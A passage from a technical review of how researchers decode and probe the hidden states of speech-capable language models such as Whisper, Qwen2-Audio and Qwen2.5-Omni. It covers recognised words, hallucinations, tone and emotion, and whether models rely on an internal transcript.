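| Flickr8k, picture captions | 68.3% (10.8%) | 87.5% (6.8%) |
| TED-LIUM, talks | 64.1% (8.6%) | 87.9% (8.4%) |
| People's Speech, mixed sources | 56.8% (5.4%) | 94.6% (8.0%) |
| LibriSpeech, audiobooks | 47.1% (7.0%) | 85.6% (8.5%) |
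| VoxPopuli, European Parliament | 26.3% (6.4%) | 91.5% (9.1%) |
| SWC, Wikipedia articles | 24.5% (6.2%) | 82.1% (7.3%) |
| All natural speech | 40.3% (6.3%) | 89.4% (8.2%) |

Word frequency explains little of this, since both methods find the spoken word far more often than its matched competitors. The latent lens does three times as well on VCTK as on parliamentary speeches, but the probe finds more than 90% of the words in both. So when the latent lens misses a word in a parliamentary speech, the model's hidden states probably still contain enough information about the sound to identify it.

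Longer and rarer words may explain the drop. They often take several tokens, and the latent lens has fewer written examples of them from which to build a reference vector. Unfamiliar recordings are an unlikely cause, because the training data for SIMS-Llama included speech from VoxPopuli and SWC, where the latent lens does worst, and none from VCTK or Flickr8k, where it does best.

If a well-trained probe can't separate "nine" from "five", the distinction has probably been lost from the hidden states or become hard to use. Failure to separate them with the logit lens is only weak evidence of this.

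### Which training makes words readable

To find out where implicit transcription comes from, Sternberg and colleagues trained seven more versions of the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. Some started from the finished text model and others from random weights, and the mix of training data varied. The table gives logit lens results for the current word, with the official model listed first.

| Starting point | Training data | In the top 10 | In the top 30 |
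|---|---|---|---|
| Text model (official SIMS) | Speech, text, one-third interleaved | 61.9% | 73.8% |
| Text model | Speech, text, one-third interleaved | 48.8% | 61.6% |
| Text model | Speech, text, two-thirds interleaved | 49.1% | 65.0% |
| Text model | Speech, text, five-sixths interleaved | 2.7% | 17.0% |
| Text model | Speech and text, kept apart | 3.8% | 18.9% |
| Text model | Speech only | 0.2% | 2.8% |
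| Random weights | Speech and text, kept apart | 5.8% | 25.3% |
| Random weights | Speech, text, one-third interleaved | 2.2% | 15.6% |

Neither starting from a text model nor training on interleaved data is enough alone. A model that starts from random weights has no written vocabulary to connect with the sounds. Without sentences that mix speech and text, little in the training teaches a model to connect the two.

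The second row of the table repeats the official recipe but scores 13 points lower, so small differences between rows mean little. These data are therefore not grounds for preferring one-third interleaving to two-thirds. Long candidate lists also make weak models look better than they are. The randomly initialised model with separate speech and text never ranks the right word first, but it has a quarter of the words in its top 30, presumably because many of the spoken words are common ones such as "the" and "is".

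The collapse at five-sixths is harder to explain. Sternberg and colleagues suggest that so much interleaving shifts the training distribution or leaves too little unmixed speech and text. Only one model had that mixture, so an unlucky training run could also be the cause. They also used only the logit lens here, so the 2.7% may mean that this method can't read the words, not that the model failed to hear them. The Qwen2.5 model would also have scored poorly on this measure. On standard tests of speech modelling, randomly initialised models and those without interleaving did worse than the rest, as expected, which makes it less likely that the five-sixths model failed to hear many of the words. A probe on its hidden states would be a better test.

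The table is therefore a guide to which models suit the logit lens. It does not rank them as listeners.

### Unfinished words and lasting errors

Even where the logit lens works well, it can return a word that nobody said. Sternberg and colleagues played single words to SIMS-Llama and tracked the readings over time. For "teacher", the readings went from "tea" to "teach" to "teacher". For "Pakistan", they went from "pack" to "istan" to the full name. The change from "why" to "white" likewise occurs because the word is unfinished at the first reading.

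For the restaurant assistant, an early "nigh" during "nine" would not be a concern. A developer should look at the whole word and a little beyond it. The written form tends to show up strongly at only one or two audio positions per word, so averaging over all of them would dilute it. The developer should also check the readings against the recording, because some are guesses about the next word.

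Other errors persist. SIMS-Llama's readings for "lime" started with "lie" and settled on "line". The two words end in similar consonants, and no further sound was coming to correct the choice. A reading that stays wrong after the word has ended is a much better sign of a recognition fault than one that changes partway through.

Decoding still does not show whether the fault lies in the audio tokens or in the backbone, although comparing the tokens for recordings of "lime" and "line" would help. Even when "line" ranks first, "lime" may rank second, and a fuller sentence such as "a slice of lime" might have moved it to first. Sternberg and colleagues present these cases as exploratory examples and do not count how often lasting errors occur, so the cases cannot be used to estimate an error rate.

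### Readings in the wrong language

Decoding may produce a translation of the word the model heard. If a caller says "mardi" in French, a researcher might find "Tuesday" in the hidden states, and it would be wrong to count this as a mishearing. *Transcribe, Translate, or Transliterate* examined the modality adapters of SALMONN, Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-Multimodal, three models that answer speech with text. For 1,000 utterances in each of twelve languages, it looked up the token nearest to each vector the adapters produced. For SALMONN and Phi-4-Multimodal, over 90% of these tokens were English, whatever language the speaker used. Qwen2-Audio produced many English tokens too, but also many Chinese ones.

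The English words decoded from SALMONN and Qwen2-Audio, which both use Whisper encoders, tended to match the meaning of the spoken word, even in languages that were not part of their later speech training. Phi-4-Multimodal's tokens more often matched the sound. For the French "mari" (husband), its nearest tokens were "mixtures", "aris" and "ari".

The study's explanation is that Whisper learned both to transcribe speech and translate it into English, whereas Phi-4-Multimodal's encoder learned only to transcribe. This is plausible, but the three models also differ in their language models, adapters and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

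Some of the matches are weak. For example, the study counts SALMONN's "laptop" and "anticip" as matching the sound of the Yorùbá word "láti". A match requires only about half of a word's speech sounds, so a very short word can qualify with one or two. Without a match rate for randomly paired words, it is hard to know how many of these matches are due to chance.

The method fails to decode about half of the words or more, but they may still be recoverable. A linear probe identified 69.7% of spoken words from the output of Qwen2-Audio's adapter, compared with 78.3% from the encoder's output. SALMONN's adapter also lowered the figure, from 52.9% to 38.8%, while Phi-4-Multimodal's raised it from 12.3% to 32.3%. The probes used vectors averaged over each word, and the encoders and adapters divide time differently, so the averaging may explain part of these changes.

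The models' transcripts are more direct evidence of which words they heard. Phi-4-Multimodal transcribed the French recordings with a word error rate of 22%, and all of its output was in French. Its later layers recovered most of the French words even though fragments of English were nearest to its adapter vectors.

When asked to transcribe French speech, SALMONN answered in French only 12% of the time and had a word error rate of 92%. At least some of those errors were translations of phrases it had recognised. For example, when a speaker said "ne marche plus", it wrote "no longer works".

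Translation also happens deeper inside a model, even without foreign speech. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the logit lens to the audio positions of Qwen3-Omni's Thinker. The recordings and questions were in English, but among the top readings in the middle layers that were real words, 38.5% were Chinese and 52.6% were English. Frequent Chinese tokens could appear regardless of the audio, so Fan and colleagues checked where one occurred. The Chinese word for "music" mostly tracked the sound, ranking first at some point in 30% of the music clips and in 6% of the others.

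Sternberg and colleagues searched only for the exact English word that the speaker had said, which would miss such readings. If their Qwen2.5 model also represents some English words in Chinese, this could explain part of its low logit lens score. That is a guess, since the model's speech training was in English, but it would be easy to check by also counting Chinese equivalents.

Accepting translations makes it harder to tell a correct reading from a loosely related one. Nearest-embedding search gave "Sunday" for "mardi", which could mean that the model confused the two days or only that the vectors for days of the week lie close together. Someone who needs the exact day could train a probe on all seven days or compare the reading with those for recordings of the other six.

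Fan and colleagues also found words that were related to a clip but absent from it. For a recording of a skateboard, a Chinese word for skiing appeared for several layers, never ranked first, and then disappeared. In a clip about a transplant, the speaker named the organ, and "kidney" ranked first even though it was not in the written question. It is necessary to listen to both recordings to tell which word was recognised and which was only an association.

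Written context can produce a third kind of false hit. If the restaurant's prompt lists a free table at nine, the model may hold "nine" at the caller's audio positions because it read the prompt. Fan and colleagues guard against this by keeping the text the same and replacing the recording with a different clip or silence. A word that can still be decoded after the swap did not come from the sound. In their experiment, the question came after the audio, so it could not affect the audio positions. The check is more important for voice assistants, which usually receive their instructions before the audio.

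Even genuine readings may be hard to find. In Qwen3-Omni, only 4% to 30% of the audio positions carried the relevant concept, depending on the clip, and decoding a position picked at random often produced noise.

### Fluent text that nobody said

Some decoding methods return complete, grammatical sentences that have little to do with the recording, and these errors are harder to recognise than noise. *Beyond Transcription* (Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues, 2025) studied speech recognition in Whisper, whose encoder and decoder have 32 layers each, and in Qwen2-Audio. Both models write transcripts, so one can compare what decoding finds at each layer with the model's final transcript.

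Glazer and colleagues introduced a method they call the encoder lens. It takes the states from an intermediate encoder layer, skips the remaining encoder layers, applies the final normalisation and passes the result to the model's decoder, which writes a transcript as usual. They applied it to 400 recordings in English, Spanish and Chinese.

With Whisper, the states from the first 20 or so layers mostly produced empty output or punctuation. Between layers 20 and 27, the decoder sometimes wrote a phrase that started like the recording and then diverged from it. At layer 26, for example, it turned "Yes, I need repose" into a sentence about needing to go to the bathroom. From layer 27, about 60% of the samples produced looping output. At layer 30, a recording that began "They worry me terribly" became "They worry me", repeated over and over. Only the last two layers reliably produced the correct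 text.

Qwen2-Audio failed in a different way. Decoding its last five layers gave accurate transcripts, but for 390 of the 400 recordings, at least one earlier layer produced the sentence "Kids are talking by the door". Glazer and colleagues regard this sentence as memorised training data and tentatively trace it to RAVDESS, a collection of acted emotional speech.

Qwen2-Audio's language model had never learned to work with half-processed sound, so when it was given states from layer 19 that it could not interpret, it produced a familiar sentence about children by a door. This does not show that the model heard those words at layer 19 and changed its interpretation later. Similarly, in the bathroom example, "Yes, I need" probably came from the recording, since it matches, and the rest probably came from the decoder's knowledge of how English sentences continue. The encoder lens therefore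 helps identify the layer at which the decoder can start to use the states, but the words it returns before that layer are poor evidence of what the model heard.

Glazer and colleagues applied the logit lens to the layers that produce the transcript, using 100 utterances in each of six languages. In both models, the token that is eventually output has a low probability until about layer 20 and an average probability of around 0.8 at the end. From about layer 25, the other leading candidates also sound more like it. A wrong candidate at layer 15 is therefore normal and does not indicate a recognition error.

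Depth can also mislead in the opposite direction, by making information seem to vanish. Rahul, B. S. and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model*, examined Google's Gemma-4-12B, which has no speech encoder. The model cuts the waveform into 40-millisecond slices and sends each through a single linear projection, so the backbone itself must recognise speech sounds. The researchers trained probes on 4,620 recorded sentences from the TIMIT corpus, whose annotations mark where every speech sound starts and ends.

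The probes' average F1 score across 57 speech sounds (1 is perfect) rose from 0.04 at the input to a peak of 0.65 at layer 11, then fell to 0.13 at layer 24 and 0.08 at layer 48. Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed near 0.015, so memorisation by the probes does not explain the peak. A developer who tested only layer 24 might conclude that Gemma doesn't distinguish the "n" of "nine" from the "f" of "five", even though the distinction was much clearer at layer 11.

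The later layers may have replaced the sounds with words, in which case nothing important was lost. Rahul and colleagues did not probe for whole words, so we can't tell from their results whether this happened. They also stress that the model does not necessarily use a property just because a probe can read it from the hidden states.

### The right sound, the wrong transcript

Decoding and related methods sometimes find a real fault. Glazer and colleagues synthesised 700 spoken sentences, each with an unexpected word that sounds like a likelier one, such as "white lice" where the context suggests "white rice". Whisper wrote the likelier word in 153 cases and Qwen2-Audio in 251. A transcript with "rice" doesn't show whether the model failed to detect the first consonant or detected it but still wrote the word that fit the context.

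To find out, they used activation patching, which transfers internal values from one run of a model to another and checks whether the output changes. The second run here processed white noise. For one component at a time, such as an attention block, they blended the values from the two runs:

$$\tilde{a} = (1-\alpha)\,a_{\text{sentence}} + \alpha\,a_{\text{noise}}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the intervention. White noise does not contain the word "lice", so if the model writes "lice" after the patch, information about the word must have survived elsewhere in its processing of the sentence, and the patched component was helping to suppress it.

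Patching restored the spoken word in 136 of Whisper's 153 errors (88.9%) and in 176 of Qwen2-Audio's 251 (70.1%). So in most of these errors, the models had encoded the sound but written a different word. Patching the encoder worked at least as often as patching the decoder, both in Whisper (130 cases against 126) and in Qwen2-Audio (171 against 147). The encoder seems to represent which words are likely as well as how they sound. In line with this, linear probes on its last layer distinguished categories of words, such as countries and clothing, with an average accuracy of 85.6%.

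The recovery rates may be somewhat too high. The successes in the encoder and the decoder overlap, which suggests that a sentence counted as restored if any one of many possible patches worked. When two words are nearly tied, a random disturbance will sometimes change the output to the right one. It would help to know how often the same patches turn a correct transcript into a wrong one.

A fault of this kind in the restaurant assistant would look like a mishearing to an outside observer. If most callers who want a table for two ask for seven o'clock, the model might put "seven" where a caller said "eleven".

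A conflicting picture can have a similar effect. *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (2026) paired sounds with images that contradicted them. Qwen2.5-Omni's captions for these clips reflected the audio only 23% of the time, compared with 60% when sound and image agreed. Yet a language model acting as judge found 61.4% of the sound events among the words that the logit lens produced at the audio positions. The 23% and 61.4% figures are not strictly comparable, because dozens of decoded words are more likely to include the right event than one caption is. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that the model had recognised much of what its captions left out. The study tested sounds rather than spoken words, but it shows how decoding can indicate that a model recognised audio missing from its output.

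Finding a word in the hidden states does not prove that the model's answer depends on it. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) therefore applies the logit lens, then erases information from the hidden states of Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio and tests the effect on their answers.

Whisper also produces words when nobody has spoken. These hallucinations are a problem in phone calls, which contain plenty of silence and background noise. Glazer and colleagues collected 400 recordings of speech and 400 of other sounds, focusing on sounds that Whisper had turned into coherent words. Linear probes on the decoder's state at the final token separated the two groups perfectly in layers 10 to 28.

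The probes used states that Whisper computed after it had written the text, so they may have relied on a recognisable style in hallucinated transcripts. The speech and the other sounds also came from different collections, so differences in the recordings could have helped the probes. The result therefore doesn't establish that Whisper detects the absence of speech and writes a sentence anyway.

A related test avoids some of these problems by comparing speech with speech. A probe has to separate perfect transcripts from very bad ones, with the same distribution of lengths in both groups. For Whisper, the best probe was right 93.4% of the time on LibriSpeech and 88.1% on Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' recordings. For Qwen2-Audio, the figures were 70.2% and 83.6%. Transcripts were labeled bad if they had a high word error rate, so they can include ordinary misrecognition as well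 as the hallucinations that Glazer and colleagues say the probe predicts. The probe could warn a developer that a transcript is unreliable, but it wouldn't show which word is wrong.

Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) later showed, in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, that hallucinations can be predicted before Whisper produces any text. A linear boundary in the encoder's states can separate audio that leads to hallucinations from audio that does not. They then changed those states while Whisper ran to reduce hallucinations. Their most successful method used a sparse autoencoder, which represents a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large set. On recordings without speech, it reduced the share of hallucinated transcripts from 86.88% to 27.33% for the large model that Glazer and colleagues had studied,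 and from 72.63% to 14.11% for a small one. Transcripts of real speech became slightly worse.

The fault that has been located most clearly is Whisper's tendency to sometimes repeat a phrase without end. For example, a speaker says "hey" ten times and the transcript contains hundreds. Glazer and colleagues gathered 102 English and Japanese utterances that tend to cause this. They then patched individual decoder components, replacing their output with values from a clean recording that causes no loop. Patching the self-attention and feed-forward blocks made no measurable difference. Patching cross-attention, which the decoder uses to draw on the encoded sound, stopped the repetition in 76% of cases at layer 23 and another 13% at layer 18. Targeting just one of the decoder's 640 such attention heads, in layer 18, suppressed 78.1% of the repetitions.

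These loops suggest that the decoder lost its place in the audio, not that Whisper heard the phrase hundreds of times. A list of decoded words would not have revealed this. Glazer and colleagues propose monitoring or adjusting the components responsible. Their experiment measured whether the loops stopped, using utterances chosen because they cause loops, so a developer would still have to check that the adjustment leaves ordinary transcripts intact.

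## Can decoding show that the model noticed tone, emotion or the speaker?

A caller offered only a nine o'clock slot may say "Nine is fine" cheerfully or with obvious irritation. The words are identical, so a developer who finds "nine" in the hidden states learns nothing about the caller's mood. To detect the irritation, the developer has to look for a word the caller didn't say, such as "angry". The vocabulary has tokens for "angry" and "female", but none for a voice that rises on "nine" and drops sharply on "fine", so decoding can produce the name of an emotion but can't describe the pitch contour that conveyed it.

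A spoken word such as "nine" starts and ends at known times, but irritation may run through a whole sentence, so researchers have to choose which position to decode. Most also choose a list of labels to compare.

### Reading an attribute at the word "is"

In *AudioLens*, Yang and colleagues fixed the decoding position by writing the start of the answer themselves. They gave three models that answer audio with text (DeSTA2, Qwen-Audio-Chat and Qwen2-Audio) a recording followed by an unfinished sentence such as "The speaker's emotion is". They then applied the logit lens at "is", where the next token should be the answer. Some runs included a question before the sentence, and others included both a question and a list of options.

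They used 500 recordings for each of four attributes: the speaker's gender (two labels), the language (eight), the emotion (five) and the animal making a sound (nine). Their information score is the share of recordings for which the correct label has a higher probability than the other labels on the list:

$$I^{\ell} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[\,y_n = \arg\max_{y \in Y}\; p_n^{(\ell)}(y)\right]$$

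$N$ is the number of recordings, $y_n$ is the correct label for recording $n$, $Y$ is the list of labels, and the bracket equals 1 when the statement inside it is true. At the last layer, this score is the model's accuracy.

A second measure, the critical layer, estimates where the model settles the attribute. It averages the layer numbers, giving more weight to layers that score well above chance:

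$$s^{\ell} = \max\left(0,\; I^{\ell} - \frac{1.2}{|Y|}\right), \qquad \ell^{*} = \frac{\sum_{\ell} s^{\ell}\,\ell}{\sum_{\ell} s^{\ell}}$$

With five emotions, chance is 20% and only layers that score above 24% count. If layer 20 scored 34%, layer 30 scored 64% and no other layer passed the threshold, their weights would be 0.10 and 0.40 and the critical layer would be 28.

The table gives each model's accuracy and, in brackets, its critical layer, averaged over the three kinds of prompt.

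| Model | Gender | Language | Emotion | Animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeSTA2 | 85.0% (23.9) | 91.5% (26.2) | 33.5% (28.8) | 18.7% (27.5) |
| Qwen-Audio-Chat | 67.5% (25.6) | 88.7% (28.0) | 43.2% (30.9) | 68.2% (29.0) |
| Qwen2-Audio | 86.2% (24.4) | 90.5% (28.6) | 64.4% (29.9) | 88.8% (28.2) |

In all three models, gender had the earliest critical layer and emotion the latest. The models tended to be more accurate on attributes with an earlier critical layer, but the correlation was significant only for DeSTA2 (−0.75, p = 0.005). It was −0.41 for Qwen-Audio-Chat (p = 0.18) and −0.49 for Qwen2-Audio (p = 0.11). Without the gender recordings, which followed a different pattern in the two Qwen models, their correlations were −0.92 and −0.88 respectively, both significant.

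Yang and colleagues suggest that an early result leaves more layers to refine it, but the evidence for this is thin. The first three correlations rest on twelve points each, one per combination of attribute and prompt, and the two without gender rest on nine. All of them compare attributes rather than individual recordings. The definition of the critical layer could also produce some of the correlation by itself. Scores generally rise with depth, so when a model is bad at an attribute, only its late layers pass the threshold, which moves the average towards the final layers.

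### When the right label fades

Yang and colleagues also separated the recordings a model labelled correctly from those it got wrong. The score generally rose with depth for correct answers, but for wrong answers it peaked at an earlier layer and then fell sharply. They interpret this as later layers degrading information the model already had.

The fall is expected, because the model answers wrongly only when another label outranks the correct one at the last layer. The height of the peak is more informative, but even a model that ignores the audio can produce a peak above chance. Suppose there are 100 recordings of each of five emotions and the model always answers "sad". It gets the 400 recordings of the other emotions wrong. If one of its middle layers always favours "happy", whatever the audio, that layer picks the correct label for 100 of those 400, or 25%, which is above the 20% expected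 by chance.

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, calculate a baseline that would catch this. It is the accuracy one would expect from a model that keeps its preferences among the labels but ignores the input:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Acc}] = \sum_i p_i\, q_i$$

Here $p_i$ is how often the model chooses label $i$, and $q_i$ is how often that label is correct. In the example, the baseline for the middle layer is also 25%, so that layer's score is not evidence of hearing. Calculating this baseline for each layer would make the AudioLens peaks easier to interpret.

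Yang and colleagues did test whether the earlier information was useful. They took the hidden state at layer $\ell$, where the score for wrong answers was highest, and added it to the state five layers later:

$$h^{(\ell+5)} \leftarrow h^{(\ell+5)} + \lambda\, h^{(\ell)}$$

They tried this on DeSTA2's recognition of animals, its weakest attribute, using 100 recordings to find the layer and the other 400 to measure the effect. With $\lambda = 1.25$ and no training, accuracy rose by 16.3% in relative terms, or about three percentage points given DeSTA2's average of 18.7%. Randomly chosen layers did worse, which suggests that the score had identified a useful layer. But they chose the best $\lambda$ on the same 400 recordings, so the gain is probably somewhat overstated. They report no such test for emotion or any other property of a voice.

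### A forced choice always has a winner

The information score compares only the labels on the list. "Angry" can rank above "happy", "sad", "fear" and "disgust" while thousands of unrelated tokens rank above all five. This could happen in newer models too. In Fan and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-Omni, the correct answer to a multiple-choice question had a median rank of 2,297 among 152,064 vocabulary tokens at the audio positions in the middle layers, even with the right recording. Someone reading only the top ten candidates would usually have missed it.

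A low rank can still contain information, so Fan and colleagues tested whether that information depended on the sound. After they corrected for uneven answer positions, the correct option out of four ranked highest 40.0% of the time with the original recording, 32.2% with another recording of the same category, and 21.8% with silence. Guessing would give 25%. The eight-point difference between the two recordings is the best estimate of how much the reading depended on the original recording. They found a similar gap between real audio and silence in Qwen2.5-Omni. The questions covered many kinds of sound and speech, so these figures do not measure how well one can decode emotion.

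### Noticing, or answering a question?

The prompt "The speaker's emotion is" is close to a direct request for an emotion, so a label decoded at "is" may exist only because of the prompt. The restaurant assistant, however, would have to notice a caller's irritation without being asked.

Another AudioLens experiment supports this suspicion. The correct label usually scored lower at the word "emotion" than at "is", the next token, especially in the last few layers. When Yang and colleagues blocked attention from "is" to the audio, the score and the accuracy dropped in most cases. So the models had not stored enough about the emotion at the earlier text positions and drew on the audio again when they had to produce the answer. For DeSTA2, whose input includes a transcript, they blocked the transcript as well, so part of its drop may come from losing the words.

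*Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, by Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026), provides causal evidence from the newer Qwen2.5-Omni, Kimi-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3. Switching off neurons selected for one emotion mainly made the models worse at recognising that emotion, and amplifying them pushed answers towards it. The models therefore rely on identifiable internal signals to name an emotion, but these tests also prompted them to name one.

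Fan and colleagues avoid the problem by decoding at the audio positions, which come before the question. For a sarcastic speaker, they decoded "frustration", which was not in the prompt. They also had the model write a description of each clip without mentioning emotion, then gave it the description instead of the audio. On clips where the audio and the description led to different answers, 33 of the 39 emotional states decoded from the audio were missing when the model was given the description.

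This is the best evidence so far that a decodable emotion can arise without a request. It doesn't show that the emotion came from the voice, because a description written to exclude emotion may also leave out the speaker's most revealing words. A better comparison would use the same sentence spoken in two tones.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison for age in *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models*. They wrote 70 requests that are safe for adults but risky for children, such as "Could you teach me how to fix my broken lamp?", and synthesised each in a child's and an adult's voice. In Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio, the hidden states for the two voices became more alike across layers 7 to 14. When the speaker instead stated an age, as in "I'm six years old" or "I'm thirty years old", the states for the two ages became less alike over the same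 layers. Both models seem to treat age as relevant only when the speaker states it.

On other recordings, linear probes identified age, gender and emotion accurately in layers 0 to 6, but their accuracy dropped at layer 7 and eventually fell almost to chance. Yang, Wang and colleagues conclude that training focused on content suppresses these cues. But they used only 100 recordings for each label, such as "child" or "adult", and later layers may contain more than probes can detect with so little data. Hidden states that are very similar overall can also still differ by speaking style. In Whisper's encoder, the states for different styles were nearly identical by one standard measure, yet a probe told seven styles apart with 83% accuracy.

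### The same sentence in seven styles

That result for Whisper comes from Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Heard but Not Heeded*, who used recordings of four people saying the same sentences in seven styles, including happy, sad, laughing and whispered. They trained each probe on three speakers and tested it on the fourth, so it could not succeed by memorising voices. In Qwen2-Audio's backbone, the probes identified the style in 78% to 80% of recordings at every layer. But when asked to describe the tone, the model was right 19.7% of the time, compared with 14.3% for guessing, and it recognised 1.2% of the whispers.

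Qwen2.5-Omni described the tone correctly in 53.7% of cases and recognised 93.9% of the whispers, although probes decoded style slightly less accurately from its last layer (74%) than from Qwen2-Audio's. Probe accuracy therefore does not reliably predict which model will respond to a caller's tone.

To see what the answers depended on, Koduru and colleagues compared how well the sentence and the speaking style each predicted them. They used normalised mutual information (NMI), which is 0 when one thing says nothing about another and 1 when it determines it completely:

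$$\text{leakage ratio} = \frac{\mathrm{NMI}(\hat{t}, x)}{\mathrm{NMI}(\hat{t}, x) + \mathrm{NMI}(\hat{t}, e)}$$

Here $\hat{t}$ is the tone given in the model's answer, $x$ is the sentence and $e$ is the style. The ratio was 0.98 for Qwen2-Audio and 0.27 for Qwen2.5-Omni. Only the comparison between models is meaningful, because there were far more sentences than styles, which inflates the ratio for every model. For "Go to hell!", Qwen2-Audio's answer was anger or disgust in six of the seven styles, while Qwen2.5-Omni's answers changed with the style.

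Koduru and colleagues credit the fact that Qwen2.5-Omni was trained to produce speech. This is plausible, since a model that has to speak expressively needs to represent expression. But the two models also differ in their adapters and training data, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of speech training. The researchers graded only written answers, so the results don't show whether Qwen2.5-Omni adapts its own voice to the caller's tone.

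Qwen2.5-Omni also labelled a sad reading of a weather forecast "sleepy". Koduru and colleagues think the model detected the tone but used the wrong word for it, because sad speech is often slow and low in energy. The AudioLens list of five emotions does not include "sleepy", and a researcher who searched the hidden states only for "sad" might conclude that the model had not detected the tone.

AudioLens also did not hold the words constant, so Qwen2-Audio's 64.4% on the paper's emotion test may partly reflect what the speakers said. However, the two tests differ in their labels and prompts too.

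### How much do models use the voice?

Chen and colleagues' LISTEN benchmark has 7,939 multiple-choice questions about emotion. In one part, actors read neutral sentences such as "It's eleven o'clock" with different emotions. From the audio alone, Qwen2.5-Omni chose the right emotion 34.0% of the time, Qwen3-Omni 29.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 34.9%. Their baselines were between 11% and 13%, so these models use some information from the voice. Adding the transcript lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy to 19.8%, presumably because the neutral words led it to answer "neutral", but raised Gemini's to 41.7%.

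In the sarcastic recordings, where tone and words conflict, no model given only the audio beat the 39.0% accuracy of always choosing the most common emotion. The models mostly answered "ridicule" or "frustration". For laughs, sighs and other sounds without words, accuracy was between 15.7% and 22.7%, compared with 12.5% for uniform guessing. Chen and colleagues conclude that audio models largely transcribe rather than listen. Their results on neutral sentences justify a milder conclusion, that the models detect some emotion in the voice but give too much weight to the words.

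A model that writes a transcript before it answers may use the sound even less. Romero-Díaz, Gállego and colleagues (2025), in *Listening or Reading?*, trained a model to transcribe English speech and then translate it, with the speech still available during translation. They estimated that the speech made up only 2.3% of the input's contribution to the translation. When they altered some words in the transcript, for example from "crust is" to "sun shines", the translations got worse almost as fast as those of a cascade that translated from the transcript alone.

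Another test used pairs of recordings with the same words but different emphasis, which require different translations. The model handled both recordings correctly in 2.6% of pairs on average, compared with 1.5% for the cascade. Since the cascade has no access to emphasis, its score shows how often a system succeeds by luck.

Corrupting the transcripts in a quarter of the translation examples during training raised the contribution of speech to 5.1% and the emphasis score to 4.3%. Translations then hardly suffered even when 30% of the transcript was wrong. Speech still contributed little, so a small contribution does not mean that a model can't use the sound when needed.

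Peng, Nuchged and Yao (2026) made the broadest comparison of this kind in *Beyond the Transcript*, testing 19 open models and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 92 tasks. They replaced each recording with synthetic readings of its transcript, one in a female voice and one in a male voice, and measured how much accuracy fell. On tasks about properties of a whole recording, such as the speaker, the emotion or the scene, accuracy fell by 9.8 percentage points for the average open model and 27.7 for Gemini. On tasks about patterns within a recording, such as which word the speaker stressed, it fell by 3.1 and 26.4 points. Part of the drop may reflect how models react to synthetic speech, but adding the original recording to a written transcript gave similar results.

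The hidden states of the open models often contain this information. A probe on Gemma-4 12B identified the higher-pitched of two segments 97.9% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance. The probe had an advantage because it was given labelled examples and the segment boundaries. Peng and colleagues therefore trained Gemma and Qwen2.5-Omni on such questions, adjusting only a range of layers over which the probes' accuracy declined. Across the 11 tasks they had probed, the accuracy of the models' answers rose by about 27 points on average, while probe accuracy at the last layer rose by only 7 points in Gemma and 11 in Qwen2.5-Omni. This suggests that the models had been failing to use much of the information they already encoded.

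Many of the test questions had the same formats as the training questions, though. On seven tasks about emotion and sarcasm in conversation, whose formats were not in the training data, Gemma's accuracy fell by 4.1 points and Qwen2.5-Omni's rose by 4.3. In most of the tests, the model also answered just one question about one finished recording. A full-duplex assistant would have to notice a caller's irritation while the caller was still talking, and Peng and colleagues did not test that.

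## Does the model use the text that decoding reveals?

Suppose a developer decodes "nine" from the restaurant assistant's hidden states, but the assistant books five o'clock. The error could still come from mishearing rather than reasoning, because the reply may not depend on the state that yielded "nine".

Text is present in a model's hidden states if some method can decode it. It is sufficient if a reader with only the decoded text could arrive at the model's answer, and necessary if the model can't answer without it. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa tested for all three on Ultravox, but only for presence and necessity on Qwen2-Audio.

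### Does a speech model answer like a cascade?

Billa starts with behaviour. A speech model that works from an internal transcript should give the same answers as a cascade, including the same wrong ones, as long as the transcript contains everything the task requires. With $A$ for the audio, $T$ for the transcript and $Y$ for the correct answer, this condition is

$$I(A; Y \mid T) \approx 0$$

It means that once the transcript is known, the audio provides no further information about the answer. This should hold for the topic of a news story, but often won't for a speaker's sarcasm.

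The comparison would be unfair if the cascade had a better language model than the speech model, because it would then give different answers to the same words. Billa therefore built matched-backbone cascades, which combine Whisper with the language model inside each speech model (Llama 3.1 8B for Ultravox and Qwen2-7B for Qwen2-Audio). On CommonsenseQA, a benchmark of five-way multiple-choice questions, Ultravox's agreement with a cascade rose from 0.65 to 0.78 when the backbones matched, so part of the apparent difference had come from the language models rather than from how the systems handled sound.

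These figures are values of Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of examples on which the two systems give the same answer, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each system uses each answer. Suppose two systems agree on 95 of 100 news stories and each spreads its answers evenly over four topics. Chance agreement is 25%, so kappa is (0.95 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 0.93.

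Ultravox's kappa with its matched cascade was 0.93 on AG News, which has four topics, and 0.75 on SST-2, where texts are classified as positive or negative. Qwen2-Audio's kappa ranged from 0.54 to 0.85 on the tasks where the transcript should suffice. Two cascades that differed only in the size of Whisper had kappas of 0.93 to 0.98 with each other.

Kappa can be high because both systems are usually right. If two systems were each 85% accurate on four equally common topics and their errors were unrelated, kappa would still be 0.64. Their errors are more informative. When Ultravox and its cascade both misclassified a news story, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time, whereas random choices among the wrong topics would match 33% of the time. For example, both classified a story about a partnership between Cisco and Microsoft as business instead of technology. Billa reports that 81%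 of these joint errors occurred despite a correct transcription. In other cases, both systems misheard a word in the same way, such as "Amante" for "mountie", which removed the clue that a question was about Canada.

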